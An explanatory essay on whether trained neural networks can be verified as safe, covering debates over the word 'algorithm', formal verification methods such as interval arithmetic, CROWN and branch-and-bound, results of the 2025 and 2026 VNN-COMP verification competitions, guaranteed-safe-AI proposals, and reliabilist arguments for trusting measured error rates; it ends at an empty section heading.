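# Whether a learned model's algorithm can be verified as safe

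## What "algorithm" means when it is said of a trained network

A neural network is a function built from layers of arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, multiplies and adds them in a set order, and produces other numbers, such as a score for "pedestrian". A training program, not a programmer, sets the multipliers, called weights, by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Such networks now steer cars, read medical scans, screen loan applications and run chatbots, and the people responsible for the consequences want to know whether a network can be shown to be safe before they rely on it.

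A trained network is an algorithm in the broad sense of an exactly defined sequence of operations. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same input leads through the same arithmetic to the same output every time. (A chatbot's answers vary because a random draw follows the arithmetic.) Anyone who has the weights can print out each step, but this doesn't make the network open to review in the way a tax calculation is.

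Ed Felten, a computer-security expert, raised much the same question in *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. An analyst can examine which inputs entered an algorithm's decision and how each step used them, which nobody can do with a human decision-maker's brain. People still complain about algorithms, and Felten sorted their complaints into kinds. Sometimes a company keeps the workings secret, which is a legal and institutional problem. Sometimes everyone can see the workings but finds them unjust or absurd, as when a lender discovers that the colour of people's socks predicts default. The complaint that matters most for a neural network is that it is too complex for a person to understand, even when all the facts are available.

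Felten thought complexity was less of a barrier than it sounds, because an analyst can always rerun the algorithm with one input changed and see, for example, whether another $1,000 of income would have altered the result. A commenter on the post objected that in a large statistical model, knowing the results for an extra $500, $1,000 and $1,500 may not help predict the result for $501. A rerun may be enough explanation for a person who was refused a loan, but a safety reviewer has to account for inputs that nobody has tried.

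### A network small enough to work by hand

Complexity cannot be the whole difficulty, though, and a very small network shows why. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines a layer by three ingredients: a table of weights A, a list of constants b called biases, and an activation function g. From a list of inputs x the layer computes g(A·x + b). That is, it forms weighted sums of the inputs, adds the biases, and applies g to the results. A network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. One widely used activation function is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

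ReLU(z) = the larger of z and 0

Without some such bend between them, any number of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. Now take a network with two inputs and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The network's first layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs, one with weights 1 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and −1, and applies ReLU to each. The second layer combines the results with weights 1 and −1. All biases are zero.

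| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 |

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the formula becomes simpler still. The sum x1 + x2 is then never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing. When x1 is at least as large as x2, the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2), which is 2·x2. When x1 is smaller than x2, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is x1 + x2. One expression covers both cases:

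f(x1, x2) = x2 + min(x1, x2)

The network adds the smaller of its two inputs to the second input. That sentence fully describes its behaviour on this range, and a schoolchild can check it. Is the network safe?

Suppose the output sets the pressure on a car's brakes, from 0 for none to 2 for full. Let x1 be the car's speed and x2 the closeness of the nearest obstacle, each scaled from 0 to 1. At full speed on an empty road, the input (1, 0), the car does not brake. At full speed with an obstacle directly ahead, the input (1, 1), it brakes fully. If we swap the labels, so that x1 is closeness and x2 is speed, the input (0, 1) describes a fast car on an empty road, and the car brakes at half pressure for no reason, with traffic behind it. If we instead keep the original labels but connect the output to the accelerator, the car speeds up hardest when it is fast and about to hit something. The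 arithmetic is identical in all three cars. Even for the first car, the formula doesn't determine whether half pressure is enough at half speed with an obstacle at closeness 0.5. That depends on the brakes, the road and what the maker has committed to prevent. A mathematician could prove a property of this network, as the next section does, but someone would first have to say which property matters.

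Philosophers of computing have collected similar cases. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, discusses a short program for finding the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. Given the numerals "115" and "20" in base ten, a machine running the program correctly outputs "5". In base thirteen the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so a machine that performs the same manipulations and prints "5" gives a base-thirteen user the wrong answer. In another example, which Rapaport takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, one computer plays chess and another simulates the Six Day War, yet their internal workings match step for step. The people who use a machine determine what its inputs and outputs stand for.

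### The dispute over the word

In June 2017, Felten's post led a few engineers on the System Safety mailing list, hosted at Bielefeld University, to argue over whether the word "algorithm" already includes a purpose. Peter Ladkin opened the thread with *Explainability of "Algorithms"* (Ladkin 2017), complaining that the word had recently changed its meaning. It used to mean a step-by-step method for reaching a specified goal, and people typically stated that goal with mathematical or comparable rigour. Now, he wrote, it seemed to mean a program that makes decisions by statistical learning from large datasets.

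Ladkin did not deny that a neural network is an algorithm, and he thought it probably right to count networks among general computational procedures. But he worried that stretching the word "algorithm" to cover them loses the idea of a goal that somebody had written down.

Derek Jones, a software analyst, rejected this view in a reply with the same title (Jones, 2017). He argued that an algorithm is only a sequence of actions, quoting Wikipedia's wording at the time, "a self-contained sequence of actions to be performed". He added that he had never expected an algorithm's result to be accurate, or even to be connected to anything, and said that whatever people claim about the result "is marketing".

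Lusty (2017) then cited the *Oxford English Dictionary*, whose definition refers to precisely defined operations "for the performance of a particular task". Lusty also suggested that Ladkin might have noticed an informal shift in engineers' usage that reference works had yet to record, in which case citing some examples would help. Jones replied that the dictionary's wording also places no requirement on the outcome. The literal wording supports him, but only barely, because a procedure for a task may fail at it, but mentioning the task gives a standard for judging failure.

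The technical literature divides in much the same way. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of "algorithm", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. Ladkin could have cited the mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1954 required an algorithm to tend towards a certain result, or Robin Hill, whose 2016 definition includes "accomplishing a given purpose". He could also have cited Black (2020), *algorithm*, a dictionary entry on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the steps serve "to achieve a desired result". Yuri Gurevich's formal account of step-by-step algorithms supports Jones. It consists of states and rules for passing from one to the next, and does not require the process to stop.

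Rapaport reduces the disagreement to two forms of instruction: "Do P", where P is the procedure, and "In order to accomplish goal G, do P". The chess player and the war simulator run the same algorithm under the first form but different algorithms under the second. Rapaport concludes that an algorithm's description can include its purpose, and that knowing the purpose helps a person understand what the procedure is doing, but that a machine can follow the procedure without it.

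On this reading, Ladkin and Jones are both right, because they describe different things. Ladkin describes what a textbook offers when it presents an algorithm for sorting or for finding the shortest route, where the problem is stated first and the method is judged by whether it solves it. Jones describes the minimum that anything must meet to be called an algorithm. A trained network clearly meets that minimum, but so do a routine that prints 7 whatever the input and all three of the cars above. Calling something an algorithm in Jones's sense therefore gives no assurance about it. When someone uses the word for a network in this broad sense, listeners may wrongly give the network the credibility of an algorithm in Ladkin's goal-directed sense.

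Like Ladkin, James Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, distinguished a broad from a narrow sense of the word "algorithm". His *The Debate about Algorithms*, published by the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications in August 2017, drew on evidence that two British professional societies had submitted to a parliamentary inquiry. He remarked that the broader sense was spreading from American into British English. His example of the older kind of algorithm is income tax, where you owe f(X) on an income of X and the Finance Act lays down f. Machine learning, by contrast, yields algorithms "without a precise mathematical statement". Taken literally, that is wrong, since a network's weights and layers are a mathematical statement as precise as any Finance Act. The difference is that the tax formula cannot give the wrong tax, because Parliament has decreed that f(X) is what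 you owe, whereas no decree makes a network's output for an image of a street correct, so that output can be wrong.

### Sorting a list and detecting a pedestrian

What a goal-directed algorithm has in addition is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a routine that sorts numbers it fits on one line. If the input is the list x and the output is the list y, then for every x:

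y1 ≤ y2 ≤ … ≤ ym, and y is a rearrangement of x

Both conditions are necessary. A routine that always returns a row of zeros meets the first, and a routine that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Together they determine whether an output is correct for any list, without specifying how the routine works. Bollig writes essentially these conditions as a logical formula and treats it as a specification for checking a neural network, as one would check a conventional program.

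Correct behavior is hard to specify for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images. The network should output "yes" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, but the images are grids of brightness values, and nobody has a formula that picks out the grids that show one. The formula would have to include a child half hidden behind a parked van and exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Bollig makes the same point about an image classifier for animals. He writes that networks "follow a precise sequence of instructions", as programs do, but that it may be unclear what correctness means for them, because it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat. He adds that anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network.

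That last remark explains much of the difficulty. People turn to learning from examples largely where they cannot write down the rule, whereas sorting has a one-line specification and, as Bollig notes, is not a typical machine-learning task. Engineers can still state some requirements quite exactly for a network that controls a machine, for instance that a quantity which reaches a critical threshold must soon fall below it again. For the pedestrian detector, though, the closest thing to a full specification is the set of training examples, which give the right answer only for the images they contain. Even for those examples, Davenport, in the IMA article, distinguishes the fact one cares about, such as whether a mole is a melanoma, from the record used in training, which may be only a dermatologist's diagnosis.

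### Five terms to keep apart

In the sentence "the model is just an algorithm, so we can check it", the word "algorithm" can refer to several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. The weakest is being *well defined*, which means that the input determines every step and the output. Every network discussed so far is well defined, including the one that accelerates into obstacles, so this property does not make a network safe.

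A system is *specified* when someone has stated precisely what it must do and has given that statement authority over the system. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this authority "correctness jurisdiction". When a program doesn't match its specification, the programmer corrects the program, whereas a scientist whose model doesn't match the weather corrects the model. A network's own formula therefore cannot be its specification, because the network would always match it and no output could count as a mistake.

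Whether a system is *readable*, meaning that a person can follow how it arrives at its outputs and describe that in useful terms, is a separate question. Bollig compares two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three intermediate values and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and what it computes is, in his words, "less clear". It gives 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so a reader might guess that it also computes the larger input, at least approximately. Working the same weights through for (93, 4) gives about 96.55, a much larger error. Guessing is already unreliable with nine weights, and networks in use have millions or billions.

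However, a single wrong output is enough to show that the second network breaks the specification "output the larger input", even if nobody has read the network. *Verifying* a system means showing that it meets its specification, so the result is only as useful as the specification. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a telephone app meant to stop nuisance calls. The specification might tell the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every few days and block any caller on it. The app will be correct even if it lets through a call centre that rings from a new number. Engineers use "validation" to mean showing that a specification, and the system built to it, fit the real need. Rapaport recalls a demonstration in which a robot picked up a wrongly placed block and dropped it, but its program carried on "perfectly" because it treated every action as successful.

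A system is *assured* when people have justified confidence, open to review by others, that it is acceptably safe in its intended use. Proof, tests, field records and limits on where the system operates can all contribute to that confidence. The vocabulary comes from an international standard on systems and software. The essential concept in its 2019 edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019), is the assurance case, a set of claims about a system supported by argument and evidence. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2025), does not cover the assurance of an ongoing service, which is how many people now use AI models.

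None of the other four follows from the fact that a network is well defined, and people who want assurance disagree about how to get it. Specialists in formal verification would state a property exactly and prove that the network has it for every input in a stated set. Others would measure how often the network errs, because they think, as Felten argues, that a well-estimated error rate can justify trust in a system nobody understands. Ladkin doubts that even a million passed tests would be enough. Researchers in interpretability want to translate the network's internal parts into concepts that people use, such as "pedestrian", so that a person can judge the reasons for an output as well as the output. A related programme looks for explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can check, whether or not a person can follow them. Many safety engineers would build monitors, limits and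 fallbacks around the network, and argue that the whole system stays acceptably safe when the network is wrong.

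## The case for proving properties of the network

A trained network is a mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. Given a set X of inputs and a property P of outputs, the statement "for every input in X, the output has P" is either true or false for the network's weights. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements. If it succeeds, the proof covers every input in X, including those that were never tested.

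Even when X looks tiny, it contains many inputs. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. If each value may stay the same or change by one step in either direction, there are up to 3^3072 possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, and a person could not tell them apart. A classifier is *locally robust* at the original photograph if it gives all of them the same, correct answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call ordinary testing fundamentally insufficient where errors are intolerable, because a test checks only one input rather than the whole set, as a proof does.

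Researchers study robustness more than any other property, but they can specify others too. Bollig mentions fairness, which in a simple form requires that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex, get the same answer. His notes express such requirements in linear real arithmetic, a logical language of sums, comparisons and the words "for all" and "there exists". A program can in principle determine whether any sentence in that language is true, so it can answer every such question about a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, although the time this takes is a problem in practice. For some other kinds of network, no program can answer every question.

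### A proof on the tiny network

The network from the previous section shows how a verifier works:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Let X be all inputs between 0 and 1, and let P be "the output is never negative". We already know that the output equals x2 + min(x1, x2) on this range, which makes P obvious. Nobody has such a formula for a large network, so a verifier has to work from the weights.

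The cheapest method is interval arithmetic. The verifier tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity could take, one layer at a time.

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 − x2 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The range −1 to 2 includes negative numbers, so the verifier returns "unknown". It can't return "false", because the range can include values that no input produces. An output of −1 would require the first ReLU to be 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and the second to be 1, which happens only when x1 is 1. The intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x1.

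As shown in the previous section, the output is 2·x2 if x1 is at least as large as x2, and x1 + x2 if x1 is smaller. Neither expression can be negative when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property is proved.

Interval arithmetic is *sound*, meaning it never verifies a false property, because the true outputs always lie inside the computed range. It is not *complete*, because it failed to verify a true property that the case split could prove.

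### Why bounds loosen with depth

Interval arithmetic loses track of how values are related at each layer of a deep network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, and the next adds them to get 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives y1 and y2 a range of −2 to 2 each. Because it ignores that both depend on the same inputs, it gives their sum a range of −4 to 4, twice the true width. The following layer starts from this inflated range and inflates it again, so the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

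They measured how fast this happens by computing output bounds for networks that recognise handwritten digits, once with a sharper method and once with interval arithmetic substituted at some of the inner layers. The substitution shifted the lower bounds by up to 5.6 in a network labelled 256×4, for its width and depth, and by up to 792 in the 256×6 network. A bound that loose is still sound, but it can't prove anything useful.

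The sharper method is linear bound propagation, of which the best-known version is called CROWN. Instead of two numbers, the verifier keeps two straight-line formulas in the original inputs, one that always lies below the quantity and one that always lies above it. Weighted sums of straight lines are straight lines, so only the ReLUs cause trouble. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the verifier encloses the bend between two lines:

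λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

In the tiny network, x1 + x2 is never negative, so its ReLU needs no enclosing. The other ReLU has l = −1 and u = 1, so it is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Subtracting this from x1 + x2 gives a lower bound on the output:

f(x1, x2) ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This bound has half the error of interval arithmetic because x1 now appears once in a single formula and can't be 0 and 1 at the same time, but the answer is still "unknown". A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope λ at each ReLU. It would not help here because the lower bound uses only the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

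### Branch-and-bound and its price

When the bounds are too loose, a complete verifier does what we did by hand. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases, and computes new bounds for each. It drops any case where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. Once it has fixed the sign at every ReLU, the network is a plain weighted sum on what remains of X, and standard methods find its exact minimum. This method is called *branch-and-bound*, and for ReLU networks it always reaches an answer if it runs long enough.

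A verifier can also split the inputs into smaller regions. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that this suits control tasks with few inputs, but the choice of split matters. If a verifier divided the inputs of the tiny network into ever smaller squares and used interval arithmetic on each, it would never finish, because on the square where both inputs run from 0 to e, the lower bound is −e, which is negative however small e is. Splitting once on the sign of x1 − x2 was enough to complete the proof.

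With n undecided ReLUs, a verifier may have to check 2^n cases, though good bounds usually remove most of them early. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier adapted from programs that solve logical puzzles, and proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, the proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle lists conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "a or b or not c", and the solver must find values that meet them all.

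The translation from a 3-SAT puzzle to a network uses one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expression ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 when it holds. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it flags any input that is neither yes nor no. One output adds up the failed conditions, and another adds up the flags. The property "no input makes both outputs zero" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, but every known method for solving those puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case.

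Verifying a network is not always as hard as the worst case. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 networks from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables to test verifiers on questions with known answers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers got all 100 right.

Reluplex also introduced the field's standard example, a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. From five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, it computes a score for each of five turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Reluplex defined ten properties for these networks. One of them says, roughly, that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score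 for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, so there are 186 cases to check. In 2017, some cases took days and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per case, and three tools resolved all 186. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

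Those 47 failures are part of the case for proof because each is a concrete situation where a network breaks a rule its designers could state. Engineers can study these situations or train against them.

### The 2025 competition

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost, and the time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

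Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The table shows the main track, which had 16 benchmarks and 2,699 instances. The organisers counted wrong answers under two rules, because a counterexample that breaks a property on one computer may narrowly fail to break it on another. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if it still breaks the property when the organisers rerun it, and the tolerant rule allows a discrepancy of one millionth.

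| Tool | Score (of 1,600) | Instances solved | Wrong, strict rule | Wrong, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors, which work on thousands of cases at once. It solved 95% of the instances, producing 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. SobolBox, in last place, samples inputs and reports a property as proved when the samples contain no violation, a method its author describes as unsound.

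Wrong answers from tools that are meant to be sound are more worrying. The SoundnessBench benchmark consists of 50 false properties, with counterexamples hidden so that standard search methods would have trouble finding them. The winner found all 50. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the false properties as proved and CORA reported 18, and both tools earned points for these verdicts under the strict rule. A verifier can have bugs, so its claim to have proved a property for every input can be wrong. The benchmark also supports the proof camp's complaint about testing, since a tester who used only standard search could have missed the planted errors and passed the network.

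### What the solved instances cover

The next table gives the winner's results on eight benchmarks from both tracks of the 2025 competition. "Inputs" means the number of inputs that may vary.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
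| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| MetaRoom | Recognising indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
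| ViT | Classifying small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, as the last two rows show. VGGNet16, a well-known image network from 2014, has 138 million parameters, but more than 100 million of them are weights in a single layer. Weighted sums take up memory, but a verifier never has to split cases on them. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs whose sign is undecided, and their number depends heavily on how much of the input may change. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to vary, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs with a fixed sign.

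ViT stands for "vision transformer". Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, are hard to verify for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply computed values by one another and apply exponentials, so fixing a list of signs does not reduce the network to a weighted sum. The benchmark's two transformers are very small, with two and three layers, and they replace an awkward step that rescales each input by its own statistics with one that uses fixed numbers. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The properties allow each brightness value to change by one step in 255, as in this section's opening example. The benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. Of the remaining 200, the best tool succeeded on 125.

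In the MetaRoom row, the set X covers slight movements of a robot's camera, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. In safeNLP, which makes up 40% of the main track, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs then classifies the list, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the small network. It shows that every point in a box of number lists gets the right class, but not which sentences the language model would place in that box. Even so, the winner refuted 647 of the 1,080 properties and proved 433.

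These proofs are theorems, and for a controller with five inputs they may cover the whole operating range. For images, each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one picture, so proving robustness for a thousand photographs of pedestrians does not prove it for a new one.

### Progress in 2026

The competition grew in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 ranked tools and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to a new tool, vibecheck, which a group at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write over two months. The group's older tool, nnenum, which won the first competition in 2020, came eleventh, though it took part in only about half of the benchmarks. AI systems can evidently build competitive verifiers, but vibecheck mostly uses familiar methods, including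 bound propagation and branch-and-bound, and the vision transformers in the benchmark are still the same two small networks.

The organisers also adopted a richer language for stating properties. Unlike the old one, it can express requirements that involve two runs of the same network, such as the fairness condition for loan applicants.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed a benchmark of image classifiers trained this way, and Ladner and colleagues report two figures for each. *Standard accuracy* is the share of test images the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved it robust. On ten classes of small images, with changes of up to 2 steps in 255, one network reached 83.5% standard and 66.0% certified accuracy. With changes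 of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design reached 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary training gives well over 90% standard accuracy on this task, so making networks easier to verify lowers their accuracy considerably. Verification is also slow, and 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without finishing.

Memory also limits verification, because standard verifiers need all of a network's weights on a single graphics processor. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques that companies use to train large models on many processors. The first divides both the weights and the calculation of the bounds between two processors. It halved peak memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes in one test, but required interval arithmetic inside the divided parts, which produced the loose bounds described above. The second divides only the storage of the weights and reassembles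 each layer when the verifier needs it. It left the bounds unchanged to the last digit and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

The memory savings vanished in branch-and-bound, where the verifier stores adjustable slopes for every ReLU in every open case. These slopes take far more memory than the weights. For a digit-recognition network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, they took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that researchers should divide the slopes next. This would let verifiers hold more cases at once, but it would not reduce the number of cases.

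### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove far more than the robustness of a classifier. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework for such proofs with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of an unacceptable effect stays below a stated figure. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million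 programme that Dalrymple designed.

The proposal relies on the fact that finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check each step. People could therefore let a powerful AI system they do not trust design a controller or write software, if it also supplies a proof of safety. They would need to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification. Supporters add that this does not require a method for verifying arbitrary programs, because engineers would ask for designs that are easy to verify and reject the rest.

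The competition already includes small versions in a benchmark called cersyve. Each network combines a controller, a description of how the controlled machine moves, and a *safety certificate*, which marks out a set of states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state in the set obeys the safety constraint, and that one step from any of those states keeps the machine in the set. If both hold, a machine that starts in the set stays safe forever, because each step begins where the last one ended. No finite test could guarantee this. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six.

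These machines have between two and six state variables. In a similar benchmark, on the stability of a simple flying drone, the world model is itself a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion. The proof is exact for the approximation, but someone still has to check how closely the approximation matches the real drone. For the systems Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, the world model would have to cover people, institutions and other software. The specification would have to express harm in the model's terms, which may be harder still. The proposal's logic is sound, but it remains a research programme because no one has shown how to build either the model or the specification at that scale.

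### Cheap machine-checked proof

The proposal assumed that AI systems would soon write long formal proofs cheaply. That looked far-fetched in 2023, but by late 2026, teams of AI agents could write machine-checked proofs of major theorems within weeks.

This could change a great deal for conventional software. Engineers have long been able to prove that a program meets its specification, but they seldom do because it takes so much work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took roughly 20 person-years in the 2000s. If agents can do comparable work in weeks, makers could demand proofs for the software that surrounds a network, such as the code that limits a car's speed or checks a chatbot's permissions. Such code suits the method because programmers wrote it in parts with known purposes, so a proof can establish what each part does and then combine the results.

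The layers of a trained network have no stated purposes, so a prover has no obvious intermediate results from which to build the argument, and existing verifiers fall back on splitting cases. The obstacle may be the length of the proof rather than the effort of finding it, in which case a more ingenious prover wouldn't remove it. A counterexample is always short, since it is a single input that anyone can run. But when a property holds, nobody knows a form of proof that is short for every network, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

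That is a statement about the worst case, and trained networks may have regularities that a prover could use. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI systems would extract the algorithm from a network and rewrite it as ordinary code, which people could verify instead. This would make the algorithm in the weights easier to verify, but only if the extraction succeeds and the new code is good enough to replace the network.

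A more immediate use of proofs is to check the verifiers themselves. Kaulen and colleagues name a long-term goal of having tools submit a proof with every property they claim to have established. With such proofs, a small checking program, itself proved correct, could have rejected the 30 false verdicts on SoundnessBench. It would still have to go through every case into which the verifier had split the problem.

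## The case for trusting a measured error rate

A proof covers every input in a set, but someone has to state the property exactly, and the verifier has to finish running. A much older way to gain confidence in a machine is to run it on many realistic cases and count how often it fails.

Felten defended this approach in 2017, in the comments under his post on the Princeton CITP blog. A reader, Peter Leppik, had argued that understanding a machine's reasons helps because a machine may decide better than people on average and still fail in ways that people would not. Felten replied that "accuracy doesn't necessarily require understanding". He wrote that in some settings a statistical estimate of the error rate can justify enough confidence in an algorithm's future accuracy, and that an algorithm might also monitor its own errors and shut itself down. He added that the value of such testing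 depends on the application. Leppik then asked about jetliners and nuclear reactors, where one failure could be catastrophic, and Felten did not answer.

### Reliability without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain how it works. This was reasonable because they knew from experience how often it helped and harmed patients. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, points out that regulators still judge treatments mainly by clinical trials and statistics. People trust human experts in a similar way. A hospital appoints a radiologist based on her training and record, because it cannot inspect how her brain reaches a diagnosis.

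The comparison with medicine has limits. According to the workshop report, the statistical methods behind clinical trials suit structured data with few variables and are often inadequate for AI systems trained on large, constantly changing datasets. Developers also retrain their models, whereas the molecule in aspirin stays the same.

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a person can have good grounds for a belief because a reliable process produced it, even if that person cannot explain the process. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this view to computer simulations, calling it *computational reliabilism*. They start from the premise that some computations are opaque. A mathematician can survey a proof line by line, but Durán, citing the philosopher Paul Humphreys, reports that no human can examine and justify every step of a large computation. Durán and Formanek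 hold that scientists may trust the results anyway if the process is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, checks that the results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

Durán later extended the theory to algorithms in general. In *Beyond transparency* (2025) he defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs "most of the time" and whose makers specified, coded and maintained it with the help of such evidence. All of this evidence lies outside the algorithm, so nobody has to follow its inner workings. Durán also argues against relying on transparency, using the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. He argues that someone who demands only transparency would have to accept its verdicts once they could see its workings, whereas a reliabilist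 would reject them because the algorithm is unreliable.

Computational reliabilism gives a user "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn (*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) objects that the indicators of reliability remain "quite unclear", and Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that neither this theory nor its rivals adequately explain trust in science that depends on opaque AI. Safety raises a more practical problem, because a pedestrian detector that is right "most of the time" may still kill someone every week. A safety reviewer needs a number, and of Durán and Formanek's four sources, the record of successes and failures most directly supplies it.

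### What a clean record shows

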